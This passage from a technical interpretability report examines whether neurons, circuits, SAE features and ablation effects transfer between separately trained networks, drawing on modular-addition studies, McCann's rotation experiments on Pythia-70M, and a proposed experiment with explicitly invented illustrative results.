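maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN,

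where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature brings less and less benefit the cleaner it already is. The best solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest.

Suppose β is 2 and r₀ is 10. The most important feature has a score of 99, the fifth has a score of 3, and the tenth has a score of 0. If neurons can be matched across two runs only when their feature has a score of at least 3, the runs share five neurons. Sharing ten requires an r₀ of 20, which takes more than four times as many neurons. The number of shared neurons therefore grows more slowly than the network, as in the Pythia models. The remaining neurons mix several features, and the mixtures differ between runs.

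The theory also predicts that shared neurons become more selective in larger models, while the others do not. Dravid and colleagues found this in language and vision models. As Pythia models grew, for example, their shared neurons increasingly affected only a small set of output tokens. This supports the second reading, though the theory assumes that the runs have the same features.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It applied sparse autoencoders trained on one seed of Pythia-70M to the residual streams of other seeds. The features' activations in the two networks were almost uncorrelated, with average correlations between 0.01 and 0.08 depending on the location in the network. Rotating one network's residual stream to fit the other's raised the averages to between 0.25 and 0.44, so a comparison that ignores rotations would have missed most of the similarity.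 But if the two runs had differed only by a rotation, the correlations should have been close to 1. The remaining gap is compatible with the first reading, as is van der Wal and colleagues' finding that Pythia models with different seeds disagree on many individual questions.

The second reading also conflicts with Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already clean. If Cammarata is right, most unmatched neurons probably lack a counterpart for another reason, for example because one run divides cars by shape and another by colour. Nobody has yet settled this by measuring both cleanness and recurrence in the same neurons. One way to start would be to predict each unmatched neuron from all the neurons in the corresponding layer of another run. A good prediction would mean the other run has the same information in a different form.

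Both readings create similar difficulties for a fixed numbering. Either the runs have different roles, so the numbering has nothing to line up, or every run would also have to use the same mixtures, as in the earlier layer with six concepts. Large frozen weights might achieve that. Position codes and other weak pushes probably would not, in which case they could help only with the small share of neurons that recur anyway.

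## Do separate runs learn the same mechanism?

Most neurons in a language model have no close counterpart in another run. It's hard to say why, because nobody knows the full algorithm that either run uses. But researchers have worked out in detail how networks solve some small arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks they can check whether two runs use the same mechanism.

### Adding with waves

The best-studied task is addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by p. When p is 7, the answer to 3 + 5 is 1. A network can solve this by placing the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, each 1/7 of a turn after the last, and adding the turns. For 3 + 5, 3/7 of a turn plus 5/7 makes 8/7, which ends at the same point as 1/7, the position of 1.

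The numbers don't have to go round in order. If each number sits 2/7 of a turn after the last, 3 is at 6/7 and 5 is at 10/7, which is the same point as 3/7. Together they make 9/7, or 2/7, which is the position of 1 in this layout. The number of steps between neighbours, here 1 or 2, is the frequency k. The network represents a number a by the values of two waves, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and gives each possible answer c the score

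cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), this works for any frequency k that shares no factor with p other than 1. If p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 solves the task exactly.

Networks usually combine several frequencies, because with only one, the right answer barely outscores the best wrong one. With p = 59, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a network that used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The scores for these three add up to 3 for the right answer and 1.94 for the best wrong one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*,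 prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with p.

When p is prime, no frequency suits the task better than another. If we rename every number a as 2a mod p, the addition table stays correct, but a network with frequency 2 becomes one with frequency 1. Random starting weights have the same distribution for every input number, so over many seeds each frequency should turn up equally often, at least if the networks train on the whole table. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because k and 59 − k give the same cosine. If two runs each used three of these at random, they would have none in common 71% of the time. The frequencies are not all equivalent when p is composite. With p = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that networks were more likely to use frequencies that share a factor with 66.

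### The same neuron at two frequencies

Suppose two runs with p = 7 use frequencies 1 and 2, and a perfect method for fixing neuron identity has made neuron 17 the neuron whose wave peaks at 0 in both runs. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the neuron's output depends only on the first input, a, and equals relu(cos(2πka/7)), where k is the run's frequency.

| Input a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
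|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 17, frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Neuron 17, frequency 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 17 responds to 0, 1 and 6 in the first run and to 0, 3 and 4 in the second. Fixing the index preserves the neuron's place in the algorithm, but not the numbers it responds to. A researcher who used one run to report which numbers activate neuron 17, or which sums come out wrong without it, would be wrong about the other run.

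A researcher who knows both frequencies can translate the finding. Renaming each number a in the second run as 2a mod 7 turns 0, 3 and 4 into 0, 6 and 1. McCracken and colleagues use such renaming to compare neurons with different frequencies, which then look much the same. But reordering neurons can't achieve this, because the renaming changes the inputs' names. Renaming also doesn't work if one run uses three frequencies and the other five, because some groups of neurons then have no counterpart.

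Some networks use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, and its neurons covered all 11 distinct frequencies. McCracken and colleagues saw the same in networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number. When they added a layer or let the network learn its own representation of the inputs, it used far fewer frequencies. Runs that use every frequency have the same set of frequencies to match. But with 11 frequencies, the neuron at a given index would have the same frequency in two independent runs only about one time in 11.

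He and colleagues also explain how a neuron gets its frequency. A neuron's starting weights, like any list of numbers, are a mixture of waves of all frequencies. All these waves grow during training, but the one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves closely aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron's weights. The proof assumes small starting weights and a nonlinearity that squares its input.

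This means that breaking symmetry with shared starting weights could fix a neuron's frequency as well as its number. Large frozen weights might do the same, though they would also change the training process that He and colleagues analysed.

### From addition to other groups

Addition modulo p is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes an algorithm that works for any finite group.

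1. Turn the two inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). The matrices must form a representation, which means that multiplying them matches combining the elements.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

For addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πka/p. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the one above. Choosing a frequency is therefore a special case of choosing a representation.

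A network can use any of several representations of S₅. The simplest, called sign, assigns each rearrangement 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. It can rule out only half of the answers. The standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons worked on the standard representation, seven worked on sign, and two were always off. Removing the standard version of ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that random guessing would give, while removing the sign version raised it only to 0.0009.

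They then trained networks on S₅ from 50 seeds. Most used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used different ones or more than two. Even networks with the same representations could learn them in a different order, which matters when comparing checkpoints. The algorithm was more consistent, and it fitted networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination.

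Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, where networks follow common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. They found evidence against strong universality, in which every network would have the same features and circuits. The general description of the mechanism therefore transfers across seeds, but the specific components vary. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIMT networks for modular addition, where motifs recurred in different arrangements.

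Even the description of the mechanism is open to dispute. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm, one that relies on cosets (sets such as all the rearrangements that put the same object first).

### Clocks and pizzas

For modular addition, the dispute is about what the network does after placing its inputs on a circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms, the clock and the pizza. The clock adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a transformer can use attention to multiply. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line,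 or slice, the midpoint is on.

The pizza algorithm gives the score

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is a weakness because it is zero when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a pizza network can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with p = 59 the factor can still fall to about 0.03. Other frequencies can make up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

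Zhong and colleagues tested whether a network's score for the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They found both kinds of network, and some that seemed to mix the two. Weakening the attention or widening the network made the pizza algorithm more likely. Only about 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clear circles, so many networks may use neither algorithm.

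### Are they the same algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder gives a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. In a network, each frequency corresponds to a divisor. A neuron is active for a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the answer is the number with the most combined support from active neurons at different frequencies.

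Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, add more direct evidence. They examined two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind. In both, the inputs to the first-layer neurons of a given frequency formed nearly the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They also found similar results for the two designs across hundreds of other networks, and concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally in training.

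But two networks can have the same first layer and still process its output differently. Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their outputs. Their two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85 on a measure of how little the difference between the inputs affects the output. A researcher predicting which sums a network will get wrong needs this distinction, which the higher-level description omits. Researchers who claim that a mechanism transfers should therefore state the level of detail at which it does. Sun and Toneva's interpretive equivalence makes the choice of level explicit for language models.

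In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show that networks can learn the same algorithm but use different numbers of neurons. They trained networks to add modulo 31 with different learning rules, which determine how errors change the weights. Every rule that led to correct answers on unseen sums produced the same wave-based algorithm. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. With a rule that gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, it used about 254, although the data and starting weights were the same. A claim about how many neurons the circuit needs would therefore not transfer between the two rules.

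The effective number of neurons varied little between seeds, but the networks' output scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 across seeds. The networks still answered almost every test question correctly. Runs that rely on different frequencies would produce this result, since they agree on the right answer but rank the wrong ones differently.

### Several circuits in one network

A network may have more than one circuit to compare, though we have assumed so far that it has only one. In Network C from the start of this report, the first two neurons do the same job. If we only require the output to have the right sign, neurons 1 and 3 are enough, and so are neurons 2 and 3. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different circuits for the same network.

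Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit and interpretation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 different circuits that each solved the task perfectly on their own, and 25 different logic-gate interpretations that exactly matched the neurons' activations.

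They then started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. XOR has at least two.

- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

To test whether a network uses an algorithm, researchers change an intermediate result in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then check whether the outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons. So even a perfect score on a causal test doesn't show that the network uses one algorithm rather than the other.

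These networks are tiny, and the problem could be smaller or larger in realistic ones. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that networks with wider hidden layers have significantly more equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks also led to more redundant circuits, while penalties that push weights towards zero were only weakly related to uniqueness. The effect of width is a problem for symmetry breaking, which works best in wide networks when judged by loss barriers, because the networks that are easiest to average may also have the most equivalent circuits.

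### Repeating the search on the same network

Researchers can't check every circuit in a large model, so they estimate which connections matter. EAP-IG, a common method, uses gradients to score each connection and keeps the top-scoring ones. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 candidate connections in this kind of analysis, and small changes in the scores can move many of them across the cutoff. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard in which the circuits from EAP-IG changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. The circuits also varied substantially between repeats with the same prompts.

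Anani and colleagues' remedy is to repeat the search on random parts of the data and keep only what recurs.

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability p (0.6 for their image classifiers).
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Do this 1,000 times and count how often each part appears.
4. Keep a part if it clearly appears in more than a share τ of the circuits (95% for images). Parts that are consistently absent are certified as outside the circuit, and undecided ones are left out too.

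They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For the image settings, r is 1. The certified circuits were also better than ordinary ones. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits kept about 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy on the classes they were meant to detect, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and reached 83%.

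Anani and colleagues then ran the whole procedure 40 times with different random seeds for 100 image classes. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.973, which means that two circuits of 1,000 parts each would share about 986.

The seed here determined which examples the procedure deleted, and the trained network was the same every time. Researchers also use "seed" for the randomness in training, but this result is not evidence that circuits recur across training runs. Channel 17 was always the same channel, so circuits could be compared by channel number. Between two separately trained networks, the same measure would mostly reflect the arbitrary numbering. Even if both had identical circuits apart from the order of their channels, circuits with 34% of the channels would overlap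 by only about 0.2.

The 0.973 overlap is still useful for comparing training runs because it shows how much disagreement comes from the search itself. If repeated searches on one network overlapped by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.6 between two matched networks would not be evidence that they had learned different mechanisms.

### What a fixed numbering leaves unsolved

If researchers fixed the numbering perfectly and a circuit from one run still failed in another, the failure could have several causes, which would need different checks.

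| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The runs use the same algorithm with different content, such as other frequencies | Translate the content, for example by renaming the inputs, and test the circuit again |
| The runs use different algorithms | Find inputs on which the algorithms make different predictions, such as nearly opposite numbers for the clock and the pizza |
| The runs spread the algorithm over different numbers of neurons | Compare whole groups of neurons, such as all those with one frequency |
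| Each network has several circuits, and the researchers found different ones | Look for the first run's circuit in the second network, even if the search there returned another |
| The search is unreliable | Repeat it on the same network |

Researchers can measure the reliability of the search, and look for alternative circuits, before they train a second network.

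## Does a causal prediction made on one run hold on another?

The most direct way to test a finding on a second network is to predict what an intervention will do there. If switching off a part of run A raises the loss by 2, switching off its counterpart in run B should also raise the loss by about 2. Most of the evidence so far is less direct, because it compares weights, activations or attention patterns. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, published in May 2026 by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, comes closest to testing such predictions. It is one author's work on two kinds of small model, so its results need replication.

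### Ablation effects in five small transformers

McCann trained five two-layer transformers, each with about 104,000 weights, to read strings of three kinds of bracket. At every position, each network had to identify the current bracket, count the brackets still open and decide whether the string was valid so far. The first network trained normally. The other four had different seeds but used frozen copies of the first network's trained input and output weights. Only the layers in between could differ, so findings should transfer more easily between these networks than between ordinary runs.

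McCann then aligned each of the four networks with the first by searching over orderings of heads and neurons, rescalings of neurons, and rotations of the heads and the residual stream.

1. Replace the output of one component of the first network with its average and record the rise in loss. There are ten components, eight attention heads and two feed-forward layers.
2. Do the same to the corresponding component of the aligned network.
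3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of ten effects.

McCann decided in advance on a correlation threshold of 0.99 and a limit of 0.0001 on the divergence between the networks' output probabilities.

| Pair | Divergence in behaviour | Correlation of ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| First and third | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| First and fourth | 0.26 | 0.63 |
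| First and fifth | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The two networks behaved almost identically in three of the four pairs, yet the ablation effects in one network poorly predicted those in the other. The paper lists the correlations under both a causal and a predictive test, but McCann acknowledges that they are a single measurement.

If we treat the components as a sample, there are only ten, so a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.05 and 0.89. The four pairs also aren't independent, because they all include the first network.

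The alignment may also have paired the wrong heads. In the first network, removing the head that counts open brackets raised the loss by 23, while removing either of two other heads had almost no effect. If the counting head's partner had been just as important in the other networks, the correlations would probably have been much higher. Either the other networks rely on different components, or the alignment gave this head the wrong partner. The alignment compares weights, and McCann found that the two idle heads have weights about as large as those of working heads. The weights of idle heads need not agree between runs, so they could cause wrong pairings. With four heads in each of two layers, there are only 576 ways to pair the heads, so a follow-up could try them all on half the data and test the best one on the other half.

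### Moving a dictionary between runs

McCann's second test used nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, which share no weights. It took an SAE trained on one copy's residual stream and applied it to the others. The score is the explained variance,

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x is an activation vector, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

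Without any correction, the mean EV ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across places in the network, and was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of networks at each place, chosen to bring their activations on the same text as close together as possible. This raised the EV to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Individual features recovered much less, and their activations still correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average between networks. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15% at the worst place to 51% at the best. A researcher who moved a feature for cats to another network this way would reconstruct the activations well overall, but might find that the feature was active on different text.

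### Do the runs differ only by a rotation?

McCann concludes that transformers of the same design learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, but a good reconstruction is weak evidence for this. If the conclusion were right, one matrix per pair of networks would be enough to transfer any finding about the stream.

As a control, McCann replaced the bracket networks' activations with random noise that had the same mean and covariance, and so varied along the same main directions. The SAE reconstructed this noise with an EV of 0.94 to 0.98, close to the 0.976 to 0.990 it achieved on rotated activations from another run. The noise contains no brackets or other concepts, so most of the recovery could come from lining up the main directions of variation.

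In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE they tested had an EV of about 0.71 but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

A further difficulty is that the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers, before any rotation. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to write in its own network's coordinates, so a rotation of the residual stream should rotate the decoder directions too. If the rotation were random, a direction's best match among 4,096 others in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.16. The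 match is also suspiciously good compared with Paulo and Belrose's results, where SAEs trained on a single network from different starting weights shared fewer than half their features.

The high similarity could be explained by the SAEs all having the same random starting weights. Suppose each decoder direction ends training with a similarity of 0.96 to its starting direction, and the changes during training are unrelated between SAEs. Two SAEs would then match at 0.96² ≈ 0.92, whatever the networks had learned. SAEs can work well while staying close to their starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues forced decoder directions to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions, and explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that a shared starting decoder largely explained the apparent stability of another type of SAE.

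McCann does not report whether the SAEs shared their starting weights. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would test this explanation. If the networks differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions should match only after the rotation.

The evidence that the rotation is random is also weaker than it looks. McCann measured how far each fitted rotation was from leaving every entry in place. The average distance was 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for a random rotation, and the rotation angles were spread evenly, as they would be at random. But a non-random transformation that moves every entry one place along, and the last to the front, also has a distance of 32 and evenly spread angles. McCann ruled out plain reorderings like this one, but other orderly transformations could pass the same tests.

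A fitted rotation can even look nearly random when little has changed. McCann compared two checkpoints of one bracket network and found that the fitted rotation at the input was 10.4 from the identity, where a random rotation would be about 11.3. But the SAE from one checkpoint reconstructed the other's activations with an EV of at least 0.90 without any rotation. The input uses only about 15 of the 64 dimensions, so the data barely constrain the rotation in the rest. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists the claim that the rotations are random as one of the two that most need scrutiny.

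### Steering vectors and checkpoints

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a network's output. McCann built each one by subtracting the average activation for one kind of input from the average for another, then added it unchanged to other runs.

In the bracket networks, a vector that shifts the bracket count had about the same effect in the other runs. A vector related to whether the string was valid needed roughly four times the dose there. A third, related to closing brackets, had no effect on its own network at a low dose but cut the others' accuracy by 18 percentage points. McCann attributes the first result to the frozen output weights, which tie the bracket count to the same direction in every run. That result is limited causal evidence that fixed weights can make a finding transfer without matching.

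In the Pythia models, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the output of other seeds 1.8 to 10.0 times as much as they changed the original model's output. McCann describes these effects as inverted. However, the measure captures only the size of the change in output probabilities, not its direction, so it can't distinguish a reversed effect from general disruption. A random vector of the same length might have changed the output as much. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this problem by comparing an intervention with other disturbances of the same size at the same place.

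Rotating a steering vector before adding it to another run might solve the problem, but McCann's post lists this as an untested prediction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred steering vectors between models of the same family. Its learned maps can stretch and shift activations as well as rotate them, so its success doesn't show that rotation alone would be enough.

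McCann compared one layer of a single Pythia-70M run at about 2% of training and at the end. An SAE moved between the checkpoints had an EV of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. An SAE used on the checkpoint it was trained on had an EV of 0.907, so a rotation doesn't account for the whole change. The rotation's distance was 16.81, which McCann describes as about half the difference between seeds. At that distance, the direction of a typical entry in the residual stream kept a similarity of about 0.72 to its earlier direction, compared with almost zero between seeds. If this single comparison is typical, findings about residual-stream directions should transfer by index much better between checkpoints than between seeds. McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the "most dubious part of the experiment".

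### Matching ablations on a single network

Two studies from November 2026 tested related predictions with SAEs from different seeds, but they kept the underlying network fixed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched the features of two SAEs by their decoder directions, removed one feature from the network's activations, and recorded the change δ in the network's output. Removing the matching feature gave a second change, δ′. The error is

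ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size, ε is exactly 0.25.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

When Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, no pair passed. SAEs trained on noise with the same covariance as the real activations produced one pass in more than 5,000 pairs. So this test separates real features from noise, which McCann's reconstruction test did not do. It also catches errors that comparing directions misses. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose weights matched well still failed.

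*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined how strongly features in one layer affect features in another. Matching features one to one between SAE seeds recovered this graph of effects with a score of only 0.22 out of 1. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other SAE raised the score to 0.57. For the features selected as important in one seed, the combinations scored 0.85, but only 0.47 when the other seed's graph kept only its own selected features. A circuit found with a strict cutoff may therefore leave out parts needed to reproduce a circuit from another run.

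If findings often fail to carry over between two SAEs on the same network, some failures between two networks may come from the SAEs rather than from differences between the networks. Testing neurons directly avoids this problem.

### A decisive experiment

One experiment could test both whether a causal prediction about a neuron holds for the neuron at the same index in another run and whether it holds for the neuron matched to it. Researchers could start with image classifiers, where Bürgin and colleagues already have designs whose neurons mostly keep their positions across runs, and move on to small language models if that works. They would train ten networks in each of four groups.

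- **Standard networks** have different starting weights and see the data in different orders.
- **Shared-start networks** have the same starting weights but see the data in different orders.
- **Asymmetric networks** share large frozen weights, while everything else differs.
- **Spatial networks** share a layout and a penalty on long connections, with the inputs and outputs fixed in place to rule out mirror images.

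Matching doesn't need its own group, since researchers can apply it to finished networks in all four groups.

1. Find the circuit for one behaviour in run A, such as recognising dogs. Repeat the search on different images and keep only the neurons that recur.
2. Switch off several hundred neurons in run A, one at a time, including some outside the circuit. Record how each changes the output.
3. Fix the circuit and the list of effects as predictions before examining run B.
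4. Copy the circuit to run B by index. Then match the two networks on a separate set of images and copy the circuit again.
5. Measure whether the copied circuit works in run B, and whether switching off the same neurons there has the predicted effects.

For the first part of step 5, the researchers would replace all activations outside the copied circuit with their averages and calculate

faithfulness = (a_circuit − a_none) / (a_full − a_none),

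where a_circuit is the accuracy with only the circuit intact, a_none the accuracy with every hidden neuron averaged, and a_full the full network's accuracy. If these are 72%, 12% and 92%, the faithfulness is 60/80 = 0.75.

For the second part, they could correlate the predicted and measured rises in loss. With hundreds of neurons instead of ten components, the correlation would be far more precise than McCann's. But it would ignore scale, because predicted rises of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with measured rises of 10, 20 and 30. It would also fail to distinguish two neurons that raise the loss equally by disrupting different classes. Li's error would detect both problems, and it can compare separate networks as long as their outputs have the same meaning, as class scores do.

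The researchers should measure every effect directly. Attribution patching, a popular shortcut, estimates an ablation's effect from the gradient at the network's normal activations. On a trained Pythia-70M model, McCann found a correlation of 0.05 between these estimates and the measured effects. Averaging the gradient along the path from the mean activation to the normal one raised the correlation to 0.98, but that takes many more calculations.

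The experiment also needs several controls.

- **A ceiling within one run.** The researchers find the circuit and its effects on one half of the images, then test them on the other half in the same network. No copy to another run should be expected to do better.
- **An untrained network with the same frozen weights.** Its hidden layers keep their starting weights, and only its output layer learns, so that there is some behaviour to disrupt. If run A's circuit works here too, the frozen weights alone may be responsible for the agreement.
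- **Random circuits.** These have the same number of neurons in each layer as the real one. They show how much accuracy any circuit of that size would keep.
- **Task performance.** A method that fixes neuron identity but produces much worse networks would be of little use.

Ten runs form 45 pairs but provide only ten independent samples, so the margins of error should come from resampling whole runs. Li resampled features while keeping the trained SAEs fixed, which measures variation between features but not between training runs.

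### A worked example with invented results

All the numbers in this table are invented. Random circuits of the same size are assumed to have a faithfulness of 0.05.

| Networks | Accuracy | Faithfulness, by index | Faithfulness, after matching | Ablation correlation, by index | Ablation correlation, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Shared start | 92% | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
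| Asymmetric | 89% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Asymmetric, hidden layers untrained | 55% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Spatial | 90% | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Ceiling within one run | 92% | 0.95 | – | 0.94 | – |

In standard networks, copying by index does no better than a random circuit. Matching closes half the gap to the ceiling, since (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.50. In asymmetric networks, copying by index closes 70% of the gap, but accuracy is three percentage points lower. Matching adds little there, so most neurons are already in corresponding positions. The rest of the gap probably has causes other than neuron order, such as runs that learned different mechanisms.

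Breaking the symmetry looks clearly better than matching on these figures, but the frozen weights could account for more than half of the asymmetric networks' result, because the circuit also closes 40% of the gap in the untrained control. That leaves 30% that might reflect what the networks learned, although this subtraction is rough because the control's output layer also learns. Matching closes 50% of the gap in standard networks, which share no weights. Asymmetric networks might still be the better choice for reusing a circuit, but standard networks with matching are better for studying what training produces. The case for asymmetric networks would be much stronger if the control had scored 0.06.

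In spatial networks, the layout may fix only the region where a function appears, so researchers should also switch off whole regions at the same coordinates in each run and compare the effects. Two runs could score low when compared by neuron index even though their regions agree well.

### What each outcome would let researchers claim

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott separates five ways in which parts of two models can correspond.

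- **Functional:** they do the same job. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

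Trott treats a head's index within its layer as arbitrary, so a claim about a specific index is stricter than the usual positional claim. The experiment could support different combinations of these claims.

| Outcome | What researchers could claim |
|---|---|
| Copying by index works, and much better than in the untrained control | The parts correspond in function and position, down to the index, in runs with the same frozen weights |
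| Copying by index works equally well in the control | The frozen weights can account for the shared positions, so the result is not evidence that training produces them |
| Copying works only after matching | The parts correspond in function, but their indices are unpredictable |
| Single neurons have the predicted effects, but the copied circuit fails | The parts correspond in function, but perhaps not in how they work together |
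| Copying fails both ways, but both runs pass a test for the same algorithm | Only the description of the algorithm transfers |

These outcomes could establish a developmental correspondence only if the researchers repeated the test at several checkpoints. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads was similar even across four model sizes, but their positions varied more, so timing and position need separate tests. Trott measured where the heads attend without switching any off, and therefore does not treat the measurements as proof of the heads' function.

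Configurational claims would need separate evidence too. The weights of two W-asymmetric networks can be as far apart as those of two ordinary networks, so a circuit could transfer by index between runs whose weights differ greatly. McCann's rotations concern the geometry of activations, and a good fit doesn't establish that any particular part does the same job across runs.
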